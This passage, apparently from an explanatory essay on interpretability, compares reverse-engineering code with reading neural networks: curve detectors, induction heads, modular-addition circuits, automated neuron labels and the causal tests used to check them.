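|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
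| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The programs were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen the source code.

On the server program, 82 percent of the models' moves between functions were jumps to a distant part of the program, compared with 7 percent for the people. The people spent most of their time returning to functions they had already seen, which the models rarely did. The best-performing models never renamed anything, although they had the tools for it. Unlike a person, a model doesn't need names as reminders, because it can keep all the code it has fetched in its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

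A reader who can look at nearly everything has less need for beacons to decide where to look. But the three best models still read less when Doria and colleagues had the decompiler return the original source code, with its names and types. They looked at 65 percent of the server's functions instead of 89 percent, and 33 percent of the file manager's instead of 73 percent. They understood the programs about equally well either way.

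Some of the weaker models made something like Brooks's first guess but skipped the search for evidence. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model made at most two real efforts to examine the program before writing a full report.

Reading everything also becomes impossible as programs grow. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that about 2 percent of the programs that come with Linux and up to 39 percent of Windows applications produced too much code even for models that can take in a million tokens or more. For those programs, a model has to choose what to read, as human analysts do.

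## Recognizable cues in neural networks

Reverse engineers can recognize a sorting routine even in a program without names, because programmers build sorts from loops, comparisons and swaps in much the same way. A trained neural network has no such programmer, so it isn't obvious that it should contain anything a reader could learn to recognize. Still, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope of their field.

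### What makes a beacon work

Four conditions make the swap a useful beacon for sorting. Many programs sort, and most use one of a few methods, so readers see the same structure repeatedly. That structure has a visible sign, the swap, which is less common in other programs. Experienced readers have learned what the sign means. They can also check their conclusion separately, for example by running the function on the list 3, 1, 2.

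These conditions depend on one another. Readers can learn how reliable a sign is only from cases where they find out the right answer, so somebody who never checks won't know how often a swap misleads. And if every programmer had a private way of sorting, readers could learn nothing from one program that would help them with the next.

Brooks's theory assumes that structures recur across programs. Programmers share textbooks, habits and problems, so the mappings a reader reconstructs from their code resemble one another. The procedure that trains a neural network makes no such mappings, because it has no knowledge of subjects like inventories or accounting. If different networks contain the same structures, the reason must lie in their training, where similar examples, designs and methods of adjustment may lead to similar solutions.

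Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call this idea universality and present it as speculative. They compare the alternative to a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists in that world would have little reason to study cells in general, and would have to pick a few important species and study each from scratch.

### Curve detectors

A neuron is one of the small units that do a network's arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds the results. If a neuron with weights 2 and -1 receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is -2, and a common rule turns negative sums into 0. The number it passes on is its activation, and under this rule researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

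Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that one neuron, or a combination of neurons in the same layer, responds to. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons from one family in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. The photographs that make each neuron fire most strongly contain an arc at a particular angle. The researchers say this sign let them understand the basics at first glance, much as an expert programmer recognizes a sorting algorithm. They inferred that each neuron detects curves of one orientation and that the family covers all orientations. This is surprising because the network was trained only to name the right category, not to find curves.

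They then checked the inference in several ways. One was feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons, the result was always a curve. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the curve must be a cause of the firing, not just something that tends to appear beside the cause.

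For one of the neurons, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by eye without seeing how strongly each had made the neuron fire. The photographs that activated it strongly tended to contain curves. But curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of the neuron's total output across the dataset, because it fires weakly at many other images. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and on closer inspection many of the "unrelated" photographs contained faint curves. This part of the evidence is less convincing, since people who already believe in a curve detector will look harder for faint curves.

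Drawings are a fairer test because the researcher controls what is in them. Simple curves of the right orientation raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. Tiny changes in a drawing's angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically, which is a weakness of the neurons. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped firing as the next one in the family started.

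The most demanding check was to build the circuit by hand. The weights leading into a curve detector are arranged in a curve. At each point along it, the neuron receives positive input from an earlier, simpler detector for curves of a similar orientation, and negative input from detectors for the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group used this pattern to set the weights of a new network without any training. Across a range of angles and radii, the artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did. This is much better evidence of understanding than naming the circuit correctly, just as writing a working bubble sort from scratch is much better evidence than naming one.

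The group had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later showed that their catalogue was still incomplete. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It found that some early-layer neurons that earlier researchers could not interpret contribute to features that people can understand.

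A reader might expect to find curve detectors in an image network, but nobody had expected the high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found in the same network. These fire where an image has fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. A reader who only tried to confirm earlier guesses would have missed them. The hypothesis about these detectors began with something the reader happened to see, as did most of the hypotheses that programmers voiced in O'Brien and Buckley's study.

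### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. Researchers can plot these weights as a grid to see which earlier tokens a head draws on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which have a very recognizable grid.

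An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text, and it needs the help of another head in an earlier layer. Here are four unrelated words that have started to repeat:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | plum | seven | door | green | plum |
| Added by the earlier head | | after "plum" | after "seven" | after "door" | after "green" |

The earlier head copies the previous token into each position. Position 2 therefore holds "seven" along with the information that it followed "plum". The token at position 5 is "plum", so the induction head gives most of its weight to position 2, which is marked as following "plum". It copies "seven" from there, making it more likely as the next word. If the text continues with "seven", the same steps lead from position 6 back to position 3, and the model predicts "door".

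Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, because the model could not have learned from its training text that, for example, "seven" follows "plum". A head counts as an induction head if it attends mainly to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and if it also makes that token more likely to be predicted next.

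In the example, the induction head always attends to the token three positions back, so its grid shows a diagonal stripe. A head that attends to the third token back regardless of the words would produce the same stripe, but the two heads' patterns would differ on a repeated sequence of a different length. A short script can run this test on every head in a model, so the reader's experience matters much less than it does with code, where a reader has to have seen many sorting routines to recognize one.

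The stripe shows what a head does with random tokens. Olsson and colleagues also infer, more ambitiously, that such heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Part of their evidence is that, in the models they followed through training, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the same period in which the induction heads formed. Single-layer models, which can't chain two heads, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the design so that one head could use the preceding token without a second head, single-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

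The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This is good evidence of a more specific change, since a general improvement would not explain why they got worse at this point.

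The researchers also tested causation by removing heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention heads, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They had no such results for their largest models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the effect of disabling all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), tested on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models then did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still better than chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference, so the damage didn't come merely from losing that many heads. But induction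 heads should matter most on artificial sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute when a model answers an ordinary question.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explain why training produces these heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they analysed a modified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on a minimal version of the task. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to emerge grew with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long would need about four times as much training. This kind of explanation is more useful than a list of models that have the head because it gives a reason to expect the head in the next model,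 though so far it covers only a very simplified case.

### A network that adds on a clock

Some networks are small enough for researchers to try to explain everything they compute. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied one that performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 plus 6 is 2.

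The sign in this case was a small set of wave frequencies. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and an arbitrary list generally needs many frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found only three to eight in the network's weights and activations. Someone who knows trigonometry will connect waves with circles, and so with a clock face, but the weights would look like meaningless decimals to anyone else.

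The inference was that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. It has to work with the coordinates of points on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of each angle, and it can get from those to the coordinates of the sum with two standard identities:

```
cos(x + y) = cos(x) × cos(y) - sin(x) × sin(y)
sin(x + y) = sin(x) × cos(y) + cos(x) × sin(y)
```

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of -0.5 and a sine of about -0.87. The 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of -1 and a sine of 0. The first identity gives 0.5 - 0 = 0.5, and the second gives about 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, where the 2 is.

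The network also has to choose among the possible answers. It can score each one by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, which is greatest for the right answer. With one circle, however, the neighbouring numbers score almost as well. A second circle, on which each hour takes up 150 degrees instead of 30, separates them:

| Possible answer to 8 + 6 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
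|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | -0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | -1 | -1 | -2 |

Adding the second circle widens the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.13 (1 against 0.87) to 1 (2 against 1). This is why a network would use several frequencies when one might seem enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the margin grows as a network adds frequencies, and that the number of frequencies it needs for a comfortable margin rises only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. A clock with 10,000 "hours" would need roughly twice as many as one with 100.

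Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation with causal tests, removing parts of the network and observing the effect. They also tracked how the algorithm formed during training. The network first learned the sums it had seen but failed on new ones, and much later it suddenly began to get the new ones right, a pattern known as grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the circuit for adding angles had been growing gradually. The sudden improvement came when that circuit was complete and the memorized answers disappeared. Test scores alone would have shown no progress for most of that time. But the measurements that revealed the circuit's growth came from analyzing the finished network, so researchers had to understand the algorithm before they could look for its early signs.

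*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similarly built networks often use a different method, which it calls the Pizza, in contrast to the Clock above. In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle. On a clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their average lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their average is at 1 o'clock, on the opposite side. The average of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, so the network can find the answer by finding the right line. If the average falls in the centre, as it does for 8 and 2, that circle doesn't help identify the sum, and the network has to use other circles.

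Both methods put numbers on circles, so a few strong frequencies can appear with either. These frequencies are good evidence that a network uses circles, but we can't tell from them how it adds, just as a swap in code can be part of either sorting or reversing a list. A single network can also use both methods side by side.

### Labels from the strongest examples

A model can have more than a million neurons, too many for researchers to spend months on each one. They usually begin with a quicker cue, the examples that activate a neuron most. They run a large collection of images or text through the network, pick out the examples with the highest activations, and label the neuron with what those examples have in common.

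Judging what a neuron detects from the images that activate it most strongly can mislead, because those images may share more than one feature. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of InceptionV1's curve detectors showed clocks. A reader who saw only those photographs could easily have called it a clock detector, and that label would have fit most of them.

Language models now write such labels in bulk. For Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to use:

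- Another model received a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers put these simulated values in place of the real ones, they recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
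- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds because a vague label can also do well on that test. If a neuron fires at mentions of Colorado, for example, the label "American states" would distinguish most of those mentions from random text. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague label. They also give readers a score for how far to trust a label. The suggested names in decompiled code have no such score.

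Labels of this kind describe what makes a neuron fire, which may differ from what the neuron does next. Each neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed set of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state. Researchers can work out which words this makes more likely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, although its automated label doesn't mention John. It does so for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated topics.

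Imperfect labels can still be useful. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons, sometimes using Claude, based on the examples that activated them most strongly, their automated labels and the words they promote. These neurons generally identified harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

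### How many neurons make sense by themselves

A label is of little use if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They reported one in InceptionV1 that fired at cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and said it was not responding to anything these had in common. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships, which a reader can't consider separately.

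The leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons packs several features into the same neuron. The combinations would then be close to arbitrary, so understanding one would not help with another. Much of the field therefore turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the features.

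Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence, including the cases in the 2020 essay he co-wrote. He estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many current models use activation functions that let negative values through, so one neuron can have two poles. A neuron with two unrelated jobs would therefore count as clean if each sign had only one job.

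Earlier figures were far lower. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project of his own the same year that could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons. He credits better tools and newer models for the improvement. He also retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

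Whether a neuron has one function or several depends largely on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He sees the later responses as offshoots of the first, and explains most neurons that seem to mix functions in the same way. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives his new explanation that the neuron for cats and cars responds to both because both contain a V shape.

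Cammarata points out that, for a reader, the reason two things share a neuron matters more than the exact percentage. People can learn the combinations from experience if they follow a pattern, but not if they are arbitrary. However, an inventive person can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. For example, "Do it yourself" would have been hard to predict from "iy". The tests by Tigges and colleagues offer some protection against this, because a far-fetched description is unlikely to predict new text. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one that clearly outweighs the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

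Researchers using other methods have also found neurons more useful than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, so sparse autoencoders may not be necessary to keep an explanation short. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result and Cammarata's support each other, but they don't confirm the same number, because Cammarata's figure describes a neuron's job across all occasions rather than what it adds on a single one.

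Not everyone accepts the new picture. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic still described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features depending on the context. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a researcher could have an accurate label for every neuron without knowing how the neurons produce an answer, just as a beginner may know what each line of the bubble sort does without seeing that it sorts.

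The number of neurons involved is a further obstacle. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the part of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9 percent as a limit for 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed for a single token. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in four families:

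| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Explaining one token from the largest Gemma model would mean reading 286,000 labels, compared with 2,200 lines in the library system that most newcomers in Kuang and colleagues' study failed to understand. Most of those neurons presumably contribute very little to any particular answer, and a specific question might involve far fewer. A reader would still need some way to choose where to look, as beacons provide in code.

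Single neurons seem far more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The 90 percent figure is much less certain. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations. Flaws in the tools can also lower it. For example, one tool reported "unrelated jobs" for a neuron that responds to the Titanic because it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. By late November, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure directly.

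### Whether cues carry over to other models

Learning to recognize a cue in one network helps a reader understand another only if that network has it too. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that networks share features. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs, and similar features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They also warned that two neurons can respond to mostly the same images and still detect different things. For example, a detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies would look alike if compared by their activations.

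McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms found in small networks trained on modular addition, are versions of a single algorithm. They had appeared to be different, which made it seem unlikely that large networks trained on the same task would share recognizable cues. The researchers trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, and compared the neurons' behavior after adjusting for their different frequencies. In each case, a neuron fired when the answer belonged to a certain group of numbers, and the network found the answer by combining many such groups.

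The idea resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both groups. The networks' groups are less exact, and they work even when the size of the clock is a prime number, but they narrow down the answer in the same way.

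This preserves universality by describing the networks more abstractly. Any two sorting programs also have the same structure if the description is just "puts the numbers in order". An abstract description still helps a reader know what to look for in a network with more layers. But it doesn't specify whether a particular network multiplies the coordinates or averages them, which the reader would need to know to predict the effect of changing a weight.

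Induction heads have the best record of recurring across language models. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and found induction heads in those with more than one layer. They also appeared in three more model sizes in the 2025 experiments with disabled heads. Single neurons are harder to compare. Cammarata reports similar proportions of readable neurons in models of different designs with up to trillions of parameters, but two models could each have 90 percent readable neurons and share none of them. The evidence for shared neurons is better when models have a common origin. Shone and Dunlap conclude from a case study that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) reuses neurons' existing functions. Labels from the original model should therefore remain at least partly useful for its fine-tuned versions.

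Even when features recur, they may not do so at the same level of detail. Cammarata trained versions of his improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Someone who had learned to recognize the car neuron in the small network would still know roughly what to expect in the large one, but would have to work out again how responses to cars are divided among neurons.

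## When cues in neural networks mislead, and how they are checked

Someone who saw only the strongest examples for one of InceptionV1's curve detectors might have called it a clock detector. The same mistake is possible with text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, that seems to have a clear meaning until one tests it on different sentences.

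### One neuron, three meanings

The researchers ran four collections of text through BERT, 624,712 sentences in all. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most. This is what neuron 221 seemed to detect in three of the collections:

| Source of the sentences | What the strongest examples had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
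| Wikipedia | They report a historical event and begin with a date |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Any one of these rows would have made a convincing label.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made from a neuron's strongest examples, compared with 14 percent of the sets drawn at random, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But they also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for "random directions", which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. If neurons were meaningful units, their sets should have shown patterns more often than the sets for arbitrary mixtures. A clear pattern was therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

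Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The most extreme sentences in a collection along any direction therefore tend to be close neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection also covers a narrow range of sentences, so the neighbours change from one collection to another. The annotators added to the problem because some saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

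Some of the meanings were consistent across all four collections. The researchers counted the pairs of word and neuron in which the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none. Someone with only one collection would therefore find more than ten times as many apparent meanings as appear in all four.

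The "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence. Tigges and colleagues labelled a different kind of unit, inside the layers, so these figures don't apply to their labels. The advice to test a label on several collections of text is still relevant, and following it takes little work.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A cue can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They made copies of the models with random numbers in place of the trained weights, then used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both the trained models and the copies.

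A language model read the strongest examples for each feature and wrote an explanation. To score the explanation, the researchers gave it to a language model along with passages in which certain words were marked, and the model had to identify the passages where the marked words had activated the feature. For the largest model they tested, explanations of the random copies' features scored about as well as those of the trained model's features.

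The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. "Tuesday" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and the random weights transform that list in the same way. A feature can therefore fire on "Tuesday", and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will pass the test. In a control that fits this account, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every word fresh random numbers each time it occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance.

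The feature does fire on "Tuesday", so such a label isn't false, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about Tuesdays.

Another measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random copies. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random copies they stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues regard this as a preliminary way to measure how abstract a feature is.

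They conclude only that a high average score can't establish that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear difference. All the models came from one family, but the remedy they recommend, scoring a randomized copy of the network alongside the real one, would suit any method of this kind. It lets researchers measure how often the cue turns up where there is nothing to find, which readers of code usually have to guess.

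A random network is less likely to pass a test that involves its predictions. It predicts text badly whether or not a given feature works, so replacing that feature's activations with simulated ones can't restore any useful ability. Tigges and colleagues ran this kind of test by putting simulated activations back into their model.

### One circle, two ways to add

In networks that do modular addition, the cue is an arrangement of the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity across studies of the task, but it isn't universal. *The Clock and the Pizza* deliberately varied the design of the networks it tested, and only about a third of the one-layer networks met a strict standard for circles. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 percent did.

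Where there is a circle, the network may add the angles of the two numbers (the Clock) or average their positions (the Pizza). To find out which, the researchers looked for a prediction on which the two methods differ. The average of two points moves towards the centre of the circle as the points move apart, so a Pizza network should support the right answer less strongly when the numbers are far apart, while a Clock network's support should stay the same. The table shows how strongly one circle on a 12-hour clock would support the right answer for four sums that all come to 2.

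| Sum | Hours apart | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers used each explanation to predict what the network would do on particular inputs, then compared the predictions with what it did. Of the checks, this one is closest to running a function on a well-chosen list.

The real networks used a 59-hour clock. In one of them, after the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, the Clock formula might have seemed like a good explanation of a slightly noisy network.

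The same network contained six circles. It still got more than 90 percent of the sums right with only three of them, but about 17 percent with only the other three. The researchers suspect that the weaker circles had helped early in training and then fell out of use. Because these circles were still easy to see, someone could have spent a long time working out what they were for, much like the maintainers who assume that every piece of code is essential.

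Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later concluded, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded one network of each type from the original study and found that the first-layer activations in both formed a filled disc. Averaging points on a circle produces a disc, whereas adding angles would produce only the rim. They found much the same in hundreds of their own networks.

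*The Clock and the Pizza* relied mostly on the networks' final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on the first layer. In the Pizza network, the scores depended heavily on the distance between the numbers, and in the Clock network they depended on it much less. Both sets of measurements could be right if a network averages the points first and compensates for the distance later. The researchers still disagreed about the algorithm two and a half years after the first paper, even though these networks have only 3,481 possible inputs and every weight could be inspected.

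### Four inputs and 45,543 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation for a network's behaviour. They chose a network so small that they could list every circuit in it. It had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, or "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this even on paper:

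```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Both formulas give 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, but they get there by different steps.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that matched what its neurons did. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

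They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond to interventions just as the algorithm's steps would. The researchers found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so this strict causal test did not settle which algorithm the network used.

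As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one.

XOR may allow unusually many rival explanations, because it has only four inputs apart from a little added noise. Training a network on more varied behaviour should rule out more of them. It did when the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, although the benefit levelled off after about four functions. They also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

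Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But two explanations can predict all the same outputs and still predict different effects from changing a weight. Most people who read code plan to modify it, and for a reader who plans to modify a network, it matters which explanation is right.

### Removing a part

The most direct causal test is to disable part of a network and see what gets worse. Researchers measure how well the intact network does a task. They then replace the part's output with its average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the current input, and measure again. Since almost any damage might lower the score, they also disable the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

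In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this with 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters to find out which attention heads allow a model to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, if the prompt contains ten pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", the model should respond to "fast" with "slow".

The usual candidate was the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier. The other candidate was the function vector head, which seems to carry a compressed description of the task. To identify function vector heads, researchers record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head must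 have supplied some of the missing information.

In the removal test, disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random ones, which at first seemed to support the usual view, although disabling function vector heads did even more. But the two kinds of head are hard to separate, because heads that scored very highly on one measure usually scored fairly highly on the other, even though no head was in the top 2 percent for both in seven of the 12 models. Removing induction heads therefore also removed some of the ability to carry a task description.

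Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, disabling induction heads but sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as disabling random heads. When they instead disabled function vector heads and spared the top induction heads, the models still got much worse at the tasks.

This conflicts less than it seems to with Olsson and colleagues' conclusion that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads did matter more than function vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's medium-sized and larger models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" to refer to two abilities. The stripe that identifies an induction head was a reliable sign of what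 the head does, but much less so of what the model uses it for.

Induction heads may also be important during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Disabling heads in a finished model can't test this, because by then the learning is over.

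### Swapping activity between inputs

Removing a part can show that a network depends on it, but not what information it carries. To investigate that, researchers replace the part's activity on one input with its activity on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with famous landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one part. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part is apparently important for recalling where a landmark is.

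A part of a neural network can carry several kinds of information at once, and researchers often want to swap only one. They look for a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the part's neurons, and swap only the activity along it. A program can search for the direction that has the greatest effect on the network's answer, but Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

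Their simplest example is a network that copies a number from its input to its output through three neurons. The output is twice the value of neuron 2 plus the value of neuron 3, so neuron 1 has no effect on it.

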